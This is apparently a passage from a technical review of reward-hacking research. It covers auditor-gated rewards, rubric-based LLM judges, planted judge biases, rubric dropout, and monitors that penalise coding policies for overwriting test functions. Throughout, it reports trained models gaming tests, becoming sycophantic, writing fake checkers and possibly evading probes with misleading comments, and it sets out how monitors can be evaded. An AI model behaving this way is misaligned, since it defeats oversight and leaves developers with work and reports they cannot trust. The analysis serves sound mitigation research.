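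This works much like a learned penalty that grows with the reward, except that it cannot push a flagged answer's reward below zero. It also requires R to be positive. If R were −4, flagging an answer as suspicious would raise its reward towards zero. Beigi and colleagues' high-scoring examples average about 0.9, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1, but many reward models, including the one that overrated the gibberish, give negative scores.

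In the programming task, the policy could see the tests and could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the checks. GPT-4 classified the answers, and separate hidden tests measured real success. A second task measured sycophancy, meaning how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Gaming the tests | Passing hidden tests | Sycophancy |
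|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% |
| With a KL term | 43.7% | 34.8% | 53.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% | 49.8% |
| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% | 47.6% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% |

The last two rows use the same Hacker, so the difference between them shows what the Auditor adds to the Hacker's discoveries. The Auditor may do better partly because the reward model's activations contain information missing from its score. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine ones an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21, and GPT-4, using only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34.

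Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the tests almost five times as often as the starting model. The Auditor may have missed some of this cheating, and some may still have earned a little reward after gating. The reported error rates don't show how much each contributed. In one test, the Auditor misclassified 5.6% of one kind of programming answer (genuine or exploit) and 5.2% of the other. At those rates, it would classify both answers in a random pair correctly, and so rank the genuine answer above the exploit, at least 89% of the time. But Beigi and colleagues report 84% elsewhere for the same ranking. The two figures must come from different examples, so the Auditor's accuracy depends noticeably on which exploits it faces.

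The benefit also depends on the type of gaming in the Auditor's training examples. An Auditor trained on sycophancy ranked programming answers correctly 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one comparison, using this Auditor during training reduced gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. Developers who don't know in advance what form the gaming will take can't count on the full benefit.

### Is the later pressure really milder?

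Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can be frozen because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, so it will withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. One of their experiments supports this. When they trained the Hacker on the gated reward instead of its usual objective, the share of its output that was real exploits fell from 71% to 44%. The gated reward also increases with honest quality, so some of the optimisation goes into that instead of cheating.

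The gated reward still gives the policy an incentive to evade the Auditor. Suppose the reward model scores two exploits at 0.9 each, and the Auditor gives one A = 0.2 and the other A = 0.8. The Hacker's objective includes 0.5 × log A, so the Hacker receives 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, more for the second exploit than for the first. Under the gated reward with γ = 3, the new policy receives 0.9 × (0.8³ − 0.2³), or about 0.45, more for the second exploit, so the incentive is weaker, but not by much.

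The KL terms reverse the comparison if training reaches its optimum. Beigi and colleagues gave the Hacker a KL weight of 0.1 and the later policy 0.05. At the optimum, the Hacker's advantage multiplies the odds of the better-hidden exploit by e^(0.69/0.1), about 1,000, while the later policy's smaller advantage multiplies them by e^(0.45/0.05), about 8,000. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, and the later policy also trained at half the Hacker's learning rate, so it may not face a stronger incentive in practice. But whether its incentive is milder depends on the training settings, and it might not be after a longer second stage.

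The Hacker also had a changing opponent, because the Auditor trained on its answers whenever they began to evade detection consistently. The later policy faces an Auditor that no longer changes. Beigi and colleagues criticise retrained reward models as one-time fixes that a policy can eventually evade, and describe the Auditor's gating as continuous. The gate does apply to every answer, but the Auditor behind it is as fixed as a retrained reward model.

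They did not train a new Hacker against the frozen Auditor. Their results therefore show how the Auditor performs against ordinary policies trained for a certain time, which is more than a fixed test set would have shown, but not how it would perform against a determined search for ways around it. KataGo's nine-round defence also held against the attackers it had trained on, but new attackers beat it.

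### Ensembles, KL limits and the sign of the update

An ensemble rewards the policy with the average score of several reward models, sometimes minus a multiple of their disagreement. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble cut gaming from 56.9% to 40.6% with little loss on the hidden tests, which is still far from sufficient. Reward models trained on the same data tend to share errors, and averaging can't remove an error they all make.

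Disagreement also predicts quality poorly close to the starting policy. When Bukharin and colleagues compared it with a reference score, more disagreement went with lower quality among their attacker's answers (a correlation of −0.70), but the two were almost unrelated among the starting model's own answers (−0.05). Subtracting disagreement during ordinary training may therefore mostly add noise until the policy has moved far from its starting point.

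More recent results are mixed. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training on an ensemble of three smaller reward models with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single larger one. They measured how often a reference model preferred the trained policy's answers to human-written ones. On summarisation, the ensemble did worse with all four language models tested, for instance 59.6% against 66.9%. On general instructions, it did better with both models tested, but only because ordinary training made them worse than at the start, while training with the ensemble left them at about their starting level. Several of these figures come from a single run, and the ensemble was at a disadvantage because its reward models were made smaller to keep the total size comparable.

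KL limits also have a mixed record. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, adding a KL term reduced gaming to 43.7% but lost almost half of the improvement on hidden tests. In earlier reinforcement-learning runs by Gao and colleagues, the KL weight made no difference to the reference score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the run early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at each distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

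Ono and colleagues try to change the path itself. As in Wong and colleagues' runs, answers that score above their group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. The difference from the average is the answer's *advantage*. A small error in the reward model can therefore reverse an update when an answer is close to the average. Their method estimates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign:

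margin = |advantage| / distance of the answer's features from the group's average features

The features are the activations that feed the final layer. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/margin, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose ε = 0.2 and two answers both lie at a distance of 4 from the average features. The first has an advantage of 2, which gives a margin of 2/4 = 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.6. The second has an advantage of 0.5, which gives a margin of 0.5/4 = 0.125 and a multiplier of −0.6, so the update makes it less likely even though the reward model slightly favoured it.

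With the smallest language model, the method raised the win rate on summarisation from 21% under ordinary training to 60%. It came first in five of the six settings. In the sixth it scored 66.0%, about the same as ordinary training and well below the 78.3% of a rival method. In the runs with the smallest model, its final reference score was higher than the best that ordinary training reached at any point, so stopping ordinary training at its peak would not have matched it. However, Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the reference model, and a developer without a trusted reference score couldn't tune them as well.

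The method still needs a KL term. When Ono and colleagues cut the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.001, the reference score collapsed with or without the reweighting. The method also addresses only errors near the dividing line between reinforcing an answer and suppressing it. If the reward model badly overrates an answer, the advantage is large and the margin may be too, and the update reinforces the answer at close to full strength.

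## Language-model judges that mark against a rubric

A reward model gives each answer a single score without reasons. For tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the result, developers can instead use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A language-model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Criteria with negative weights describe things the answer shouldn't contain. Each is in effect a small learned penalty, because a language model decides when it applies.

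### Scoring an answer

Suppose the prompt asks how to treat a minor burn at home, and the judge marks two answers as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | +8 | met | met |
| Says to cover it with a clean dressing | +4 | met | met |
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 | not met | met |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −5 | not met | met |

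Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula, which ignores the minus signs when adding up weights:

reward = (weight of good criteria met + weight of bad criteria avoided) / total weight

Answer A gets (8 + 4 + 5)/20 = 0.85. Answer B gets (8 + 4 + 3)/20 = 0.75, because the bad advice about ice outweighs the good advice about doctors. An empty answer gets 5/20 = 0.25 just for not mentioning ice.

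A policy can gain undeserved reward here in several ways. If answer A included advice to watch the burn, and the judge counted this as saying when to see a doctor, A's score would rise to 1. Answer B would also score 1 if the judge missed the ice. A false claim about antibiotics would not lower either score, because no criterion covers it.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions, twice in each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics to provide a reference score. Measured against the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge wrongly credited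 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria. The strong judge wrongly credited about 5% in both subjects.

To see what training added, they compared the policy's answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. A *new credit* is a criterion that the training judge accepts now but rejected 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of new credits that are wrong:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

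If an answer to the burn question gained credit for the dressing (4) and the doctor (3), and the whole panel rejected only the credit for the doctor, the rate would be 3/7, or 43%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies had higher reference scores.

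The rate can rise because the policy wins more undeserved credit or because it has fewer real improvements left to make. Both probably happened, since the panel's score levelled off while the weak judge's score kept rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 to mark the answers. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The weak judge did more harm by limiting the improvement than by causing the later decline, which undid about a fifth of the gain.

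The two judges made the same kinds of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 wrong credits. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state, and in 29% it accepted something related to what the criterion required. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

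The weak judge's score rises almost to the end of training, so developers who can't afford a panel need another way to tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a method that needs no second judge. They gave the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to give such answers without being shown the rubric. It tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

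### Penalties the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge would miss the false claim about antibiotics in the burn example. To measure this kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained model's answers, once using the rubric and once without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts where both comparisons produced a majority verdict, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer when it used the rubric and the untrained model's answer when it didn't.

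Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7. But it rated them lower for accuracy (by 0.85), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91). The answers had almost tripled in length.

The training rubrics had no negative weights. Some criteria rewarded the absence of a fault, such as incorrect medical statements, but they made up only 8.6% of the total weight. Criteria that required the answer to include something made up 90.2%. A policy can meet more of these by writing more, and it loses little if some of what it adds is false. The problem is in what the rubrics measure, so a more accurate judge would not fix it.

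Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, since they did not train a policy on rubrics with more penalties. When judging without a rubric, the panel was also instructed to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may partly explain how strongly it preferred the untrained model.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defective rubrics before training. Adding penalties is harder than adding requirements, though, because an answer can go wrong in far more ways than a rubric can list. A general penalty for false statements would cover more of these errors, but the judge would then have to identify which statements are false.

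### Planting a known bias

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges:

reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean judge marks the answer against the rubric. The biased judge sets the bonus to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a warm tone, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical questions, for eight runs in total.

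They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most common result:

| Planted bias | General instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Warm tone | not exploited | step 68 |
| Rigid format | step 301 | not exploited |
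| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |

Self-praise took longest to appear, so a developer who stopped each run at step 400 would have concluded that this bias was harmless. It ended up doing the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained with this bias scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias and 42.8 for the untrained model. It also did worst of the hacked policies on a separate test of instruction-following.

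Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a bias sooner if the feature already tends to occur in good answers, because training then reinforces both together. They measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds of the feature in successful answers divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones. The two self-praise runs had the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, and in those runs the policy found the bias latest.

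Their additional runs weaken this explanation. They varied the bonus for two biases, the medical word bias and the format bias on general instructions. With a bonus of 0.3, the word bias had the lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88), but the policy began exploiting it at step 133, compared with step 316 for the format bias. With a bonus of 1.0, the word bias again had the lower ratio, but the policy began exploiting it at step 70, compared with step 262 for the format bias.

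How often the policy shows a feature at the start probably matters too, as it did in the verifier experiments that Gupta and Joshi reviewed. Wang and colleagues think the policy never exploited two of the biases because the features were rare in those tasks. How hard a feature is to produce also affects how fast a hack spreads. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format bias spread much more slowly once the policy had found it.

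### Detecting hacking from training logs

Researchers can also use CHERRL to test methods for detecting reward hacking, because they know roughly when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading training logs and running calculations on them. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not to the separate bonus. In a typical successful search, it compared early and late answers, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and narrowed down when that behaviour became common.

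Over the six hacked runs, the best version of the detection agent misdated the start of hacking by a total of 120 steps, an average of 20 per run. Most of that error came from the format run, where hacking emerged so gradually that estimates of its start ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. General-purpose coding agents had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors, which judged a fixed sample of steps one at a time, failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. The detection agent cost about five cents per run.

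The agent was better at finding when hacking began than at identifying why. In the medical run with the word bias, the best version named longer answers as the cause, although it cited the favoured phrase as evidence. Wang and colleagues report results only for the hacked runs, so the evaluation doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had a single planted bias, and most left an obvious verbal pattern. A policy that gradually includes more unsupported claims might be harder to catch.

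### Rubric Dropout

A shortcut is especially useful to a policy if it satisfies a criterion that appears in many rubrics and never changes. For example, a policy that opens every answer with a neat summary might score as "well-organized" on thousands of prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge scores all sixteen answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

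Ignoring rubric criteria at random makes some rewards noisier than others without changing which answers earn more on average. Suppose one answer has a 5-point lead from a single criterion of weight 5, and another has the same lead from five criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 2.5 points. But the first lead is always 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2.5, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.1. The noise should therefore slow the spread of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

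GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score used to train Qwen3 policies of three sizes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, gave the reference score. Without dropout, the two scores followed the pattern that Gao and colleagues found for reward models. For the largest policy on medical questions, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the reference score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

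These are the average reference scores over steps 400 to 600, in percent:

| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest policy, 50% dropout also narrowed the average gap between proxy and reference from 40.3 to 38.4 points in medicine and from 37.2 to 29.5 in science.

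The medical gains may be noise. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, and the lower average is slightly below the score without dropout. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the largest policy lost 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it. The peak without dropout was 67.5%, which is 10.1 points above the late average with dropout. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, but finding the peak requires a reference score or a substitute for one. When Yang and colleagues extended the largest policy's runs to two passes through the data, dropout kept its advantage.

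Many rubrics also state the same requirement more than once. With 50% dropout, two copies of a criterion disappear together only 25% of the time, so a shortcut usually still earns some reward. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. This raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and size. The 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of the two repeated medical runs, though, and the grouped version scored slightly below the stronger one.

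### Blind spots that the judge and the reference share

In all these experiments, the reference judge is also a language model. If it makes the same mistakes as the training judge, it will credit the same exploits, and measured hacking will be too low. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with a panel of judges from three developers. Yang and colleagues likewise chose a reference judge from a different developer than the training judge.

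Judges from different developers still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better one was known. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

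effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

If each judge errs 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 between their errors means that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. Agreement among three frontier judges is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a larger panel of mostly older models. Nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 independent ones on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Using a different type of judge may not help either, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors of language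 models correlate with those of models designed specifically for such decisions.

Better judges may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independence doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

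Yang and colleagues' other answer is to look at how the two scores diverge during training instead of at the size of the gap. A reference judge that is always 10 points too harsh shifts its whole curve down by 10 points, but can't make the curve fall while the proxy score rises. A constant bias therefore can't explain the divergence.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference score could still be affected by a bias that grows as the policy changes. If the reference judge dislikes long answers and the policy's answers get longer, the score can fall even if the content is just as good. They therefore also examined the answers and found that, late in training, the policy without dropout relied heavily on repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, all of its late answers ran to the length limit.

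Divergence also can't reveal an exploit that works on both judges, because both scores rise together. Finding one requires a reference that doesn't share the error, such as human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts. On a standard measure of agreement with the experts (100 is perfect), the panel members scored between 79 and 81, while the weak training judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But the strong training judge scored 80 in both subjects, the same as the panel. The panel wasn't clearly more reliable when the two disagreed during training, so the exploitation rates of 15% to 28% for the strong judge may include some of the panel's mistakes. The experts also marked answers by older GPT-4 models, not by policies trained to score well on a rubric.

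Wang and colleagues checked their clean judge on answers from the training runs. Two of them marked a sample from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CHERRL, however, the clean judge's score is part of the reward, so the policy can learn to exploit that judge's own blind spots as well as the planted bias. The clean score would then rise even if the answers were not getting better.

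## Penalties for cheating on programming tests

On programming problems, researchers can run hidden tests to find out which answers cheated, so they can count the hacks a monitor misses and see what the policy does next. They can check a rubric judge only against people or other judges. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, introduced the flawed problems that Wong and colleagues used. It compared several monitors and two ways of using them. A follow-up, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added medical conversations in which the reward partly favours sycophancy.

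### A test function the model can replace

The benchmark has 992 medium or hard training problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The prompt includes the name of the function that will check Qwen3-4B's solution, but not the fact that an answer can overwrite that function. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it failed the real tests but passed its own version of the function.

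Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers were hacks or attempted hacks, or about one in 1,100. At 256 answers per training step, that is one every four or five steps. This was enough for hacks to outnumber correct answers within 80 to 100 steps in every run without a monitor. After 200 steps, the policy hacked on about 79% of its answers to new problems, even though the researchers had changed the name of the test function. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also replaced the function. A policy trained on the same problems without the flaw hacked about 0% of the time.

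Some replacement functions returned immediately without testing anything, some checked one or two easy cases, and others printed the results instead of comparing them with the right answers. To test whether the model misunderstood what the function was for, the researchers tried a prompt explaining that the function raises an error when a test fails. The policy still learned to hack, but the rate fell from 79% to about 21%. The researchers treat the continued hacking as evidence against a misunderstanding. The drop suggests that confusion could account for part of the original rate, but they ran this variation only once.

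The flaw may also be unusually easy to find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* studied Qwen models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The models learned to hack very slowly unless prompted to look for exploits.

### Penalising hacks or dropping them

The researchers used each monitor in two ways. A penalty subtracted 3.0 from the reward for every flagged answer, the same amount that passing the tests added. *Screening* dropped flagged answers from the update, so the model did not learn from them.

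Suppose the policy writes sixteen answers to a problem: two honest solutions, two hacks and twelve failures. Solutions and hacks earn 3.5, failures earn 0.5, and the monitor flags one of the hacks. Under the penalty, the flagged hack drops to 0.5, about 0.6 below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. Under screening, the flagged hack has no effect on training. Either way, the hack the monitor missed stays about 2.4 above the average, and training reinforces it.

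With a perfect monitor based on the hidden tests, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty but rose to 0.9% under screening. Screening removed every hack but kept correct answers that also replaced the test function. Those answers became more common, and the researchers think they indirectly encouraged full hacks. Under both methods, the policy solved more problems than one trained without the flaw, and the researchers don't know why.

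### Three imperfect monitors

The researchers made one imperfect monitor by randomly flipping the perfect monitor's verdicts, which lowered accuracy to 90% or 70%. Another was a probe trained on hacks and honest answers. Its training examples covered two other flaws in the tests so that it could not rely on the wording of one prompt. The last was a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose prompt listed replacing the test function among the hacks to look for.

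Each combination of monitor and method had three training runs. With the 90% monitor, hacking averaged 15% under the penalty, all of it from one run that learned to hack. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet its penalty kept hacking at 0% in all three runs. With screening instead of a penalty, one of the three probe runs ended in hacking.

The judge's accuracy fell from 67% on held-out answers to about 50% during training. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, so many of its mistakes were false alarms. Its penalty gave some protection against hacking, but two of its three screening runs ended in hacking. Both the penalty and screening reduced the policy's coding ability more with the judge than with the probe.

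The probe did better than the monitor, even though it was 80% accurate and the monitor was 90% accurate. No run with the probe penalty produced more than three hacks in about 51,000 answers, so the probe's accuracy was measured almost entirely on honest answers. It wrongly flagged about a fifth of those, but the 80% is almost no guide to the share of hacks it would catch. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect something that comes before hacking. The result could also be luck, because if a third of all runs ended in hacking, three runs in a row would still avoid it 30% of the time.

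Three runs are too few for most of these comparisons, especially because most runs either avoided hacking or ended up hacking 40% to 60% of the time. Hacking passed 20% in one of the fifteen penalty runs and four of the fifteen screening runs. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time.

The evidence on coding ability is stronger. Monitor accuracy correlated with final performance, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At the same accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more performance than penalties did. A penalty applies to the whole answer, so a false alarm also discourages any good code in it.

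### How large the penalty must be

On a problem that the policy can't solve, the alternative to hacking is an honest failure. Let R be the reward for a hack, f the reward for an honest failure, P the penalty and p the share of hacks that the monitor catches. Hacking stops paying when

R − p × P < f, which means p > (R − f) / P

The table applies this to a simple example and to the benchmark's own rewards.

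| Hack (R) | Honest failure (f) | Penalty (P) | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | above 90% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | above 45% |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | above 100%, so impossible |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | above 75% |

In the benchmark, the penalty only cancelled the reward for passing, so a hack that was caught 90% of the time still earned an average reward of 0.8, more than an honest failure. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would have reduced that average to −0.10. In the run where the model learned to hack, a few undetected hacks raised the average reward for hacking around step 50, and by step 100 about a fifth of all answers were hacks.

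With a penalty of 3.0 and the 35% success rate in Wong and colleagues' later experiments, honest attempts earned more reward than hacks on average across all problems. But hacking can still earn more on problems the policy never solves.

False alarms raise the catch rate needed, because honest failures sometimes pay the penalty too. If the monitor wrongly flags a share a of honest answers, the condition becomes

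(p − a) × P > R − f

With a penalty of 4.0 and a 10% false alarm rate, the monitor has to catch more than 85% of hacks to deter hacking, compared with 75% if there were no false alarms. A monitor that flags everything penalizes honest solutions as often as hacks, so it can't deter hacking however large the penalty is.

These conditions show which behaviour training favours, but not whether a given run will learn it. With the 70% monitor, a hack was worth 1.8 points more than an honest failure, yet hacking did not exceed 20% in any of the three penalty runs. Even without a penalty, hacking took 80 to 100 steps to spread, so 200 steps may have been too few for a smaller advantage to take effect.

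A larger penalty is not enough, because the policy may switch to hacks that the monitor often misses. In the table's second row, a hack caught only 40% of the time still earns 0.2, more than an honest failure. Raising the penalty to 4 would make that hack earn less than an honest failure, but a hack that the monitor never catches keeps its full reward whatever the penalty.

### Did the policies evade the monitors?

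In the runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten steps and the last ten. In the other runs it changed much less.

A monitor's accuracy can fall like this without any evasion. Suppose a monitor is right about 95% of honest answers and 75% of hacks. If hacks grow from almost none of the answers to 80% of them, its overall accuracy falls from about 95% to 79%, even though its accuracy on each kind of answer hasn't changed.

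The researchers therefore looked at the answers themselves. In one run with the judge, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs. The judge was wrong about most of the longest answers. It eventually flagged nearly everything, so the few hacks it missed dominated the updates.

In a run that used the probe, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 compare 500 hacks that the probe caught with 500 that it missed. The missed hacks had more comments in the code, including comments that misdescribed what the code did. Answers from the end of the run also had more of these comments than early ones. The comments may have helped hacks evade the probe, but the researchers did not test this by adding such comments to hacks.

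*Steering RL Training* says in the main text that this run used a probe penalty, but in the appendix that it used probe screening. It must have used screening, since no run with the probe penalty ended in hacking. Both suspected cases of evasion therefore happened under screening, which does not punish the hacks it catches but still lets training reinforce the ones it misses. More generally, researchers have found that training against a detector can produce concealment as well as honesty.

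### Retreat and rebound

A policy may also change how it hacks because its first attempts fail. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) adapted the benchmark for two other small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Without a monitor, both went through the same three phases in all five runs.

For about the first ten steps, many answers replaced the test function but still failed, because the models wrote real test cases that their own solutions didn't pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped replacing the function and tried to solve the problems. They rarely succeeded, and after step 25 they went back to replacing the function, this time with one that simply printed a message that all tests had passed. A developer who introduced a penalty at step 5 and checked at step 20 could easily have credited the penalty with a drop in hacking that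 would have happened anyway.

Wu and Tang concluded that the models returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi kept finding correct solutions and never went back to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, did. They also capped the number of correct answers that could count towards each update, at limits from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

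They then built a penalty from the models' activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the job properly, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem or fixing it first. The average difference in activations between the two gave a "shortcut" direction. An answer's score measures how far its activations point that way, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the group's average. For answers with z above 0, the new reward is

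reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Wu and Tang call this Advantage Modification because it changes the rewards before the algorithm compares each answer with its group. They also tried subtracting α × z from the reward and removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its answers. The table gives the hacking rates when the flaw was present and the share of problems solved when it was absent.

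| Training | Phi: hacking | Phi: solved | Llama: hacking | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplied penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Trained without the flaw | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Penalty size mattered here too. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi's hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. At α = 1, a hack that scores one standard deviation above average keeps 27% of its 3.5 points, or 0.94, which is still more than an honest failure earns. At α = 2, any positive reward becomes negative once the score is above average, because σ(z) then exceeds 0.5.

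But the score is relative to the group. If all sixteen answers are hacks, those with below-average scores keep their full 3.5 points, and training reinforces the hacks that look least like shortcuts. This may help explain why so much hacking remained despite the penalty. Relative scoring also rewards the policy for hacking in ways that the score doesn't detect.

### Penalties that a program can check exactly

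A program can detect some kinds of bad behaviour exactly. In the LeetCode benchmark, it could penalise every answer that defines the test function. But a developer who knows that answers can do this can repair the tests instead. Exact penalties are more useful for actions that remain possible after the tests are fixed, such as deleting files.

Li and Shi tested a penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database, on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Over five runs, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per task. The agent took about 13 productive actions per task with the penalty and about 4 without it, so it did not reduce violations by doing less. Success rates were similarly low in both cases, at 10% and 12%, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect an agent that usually succeeds.

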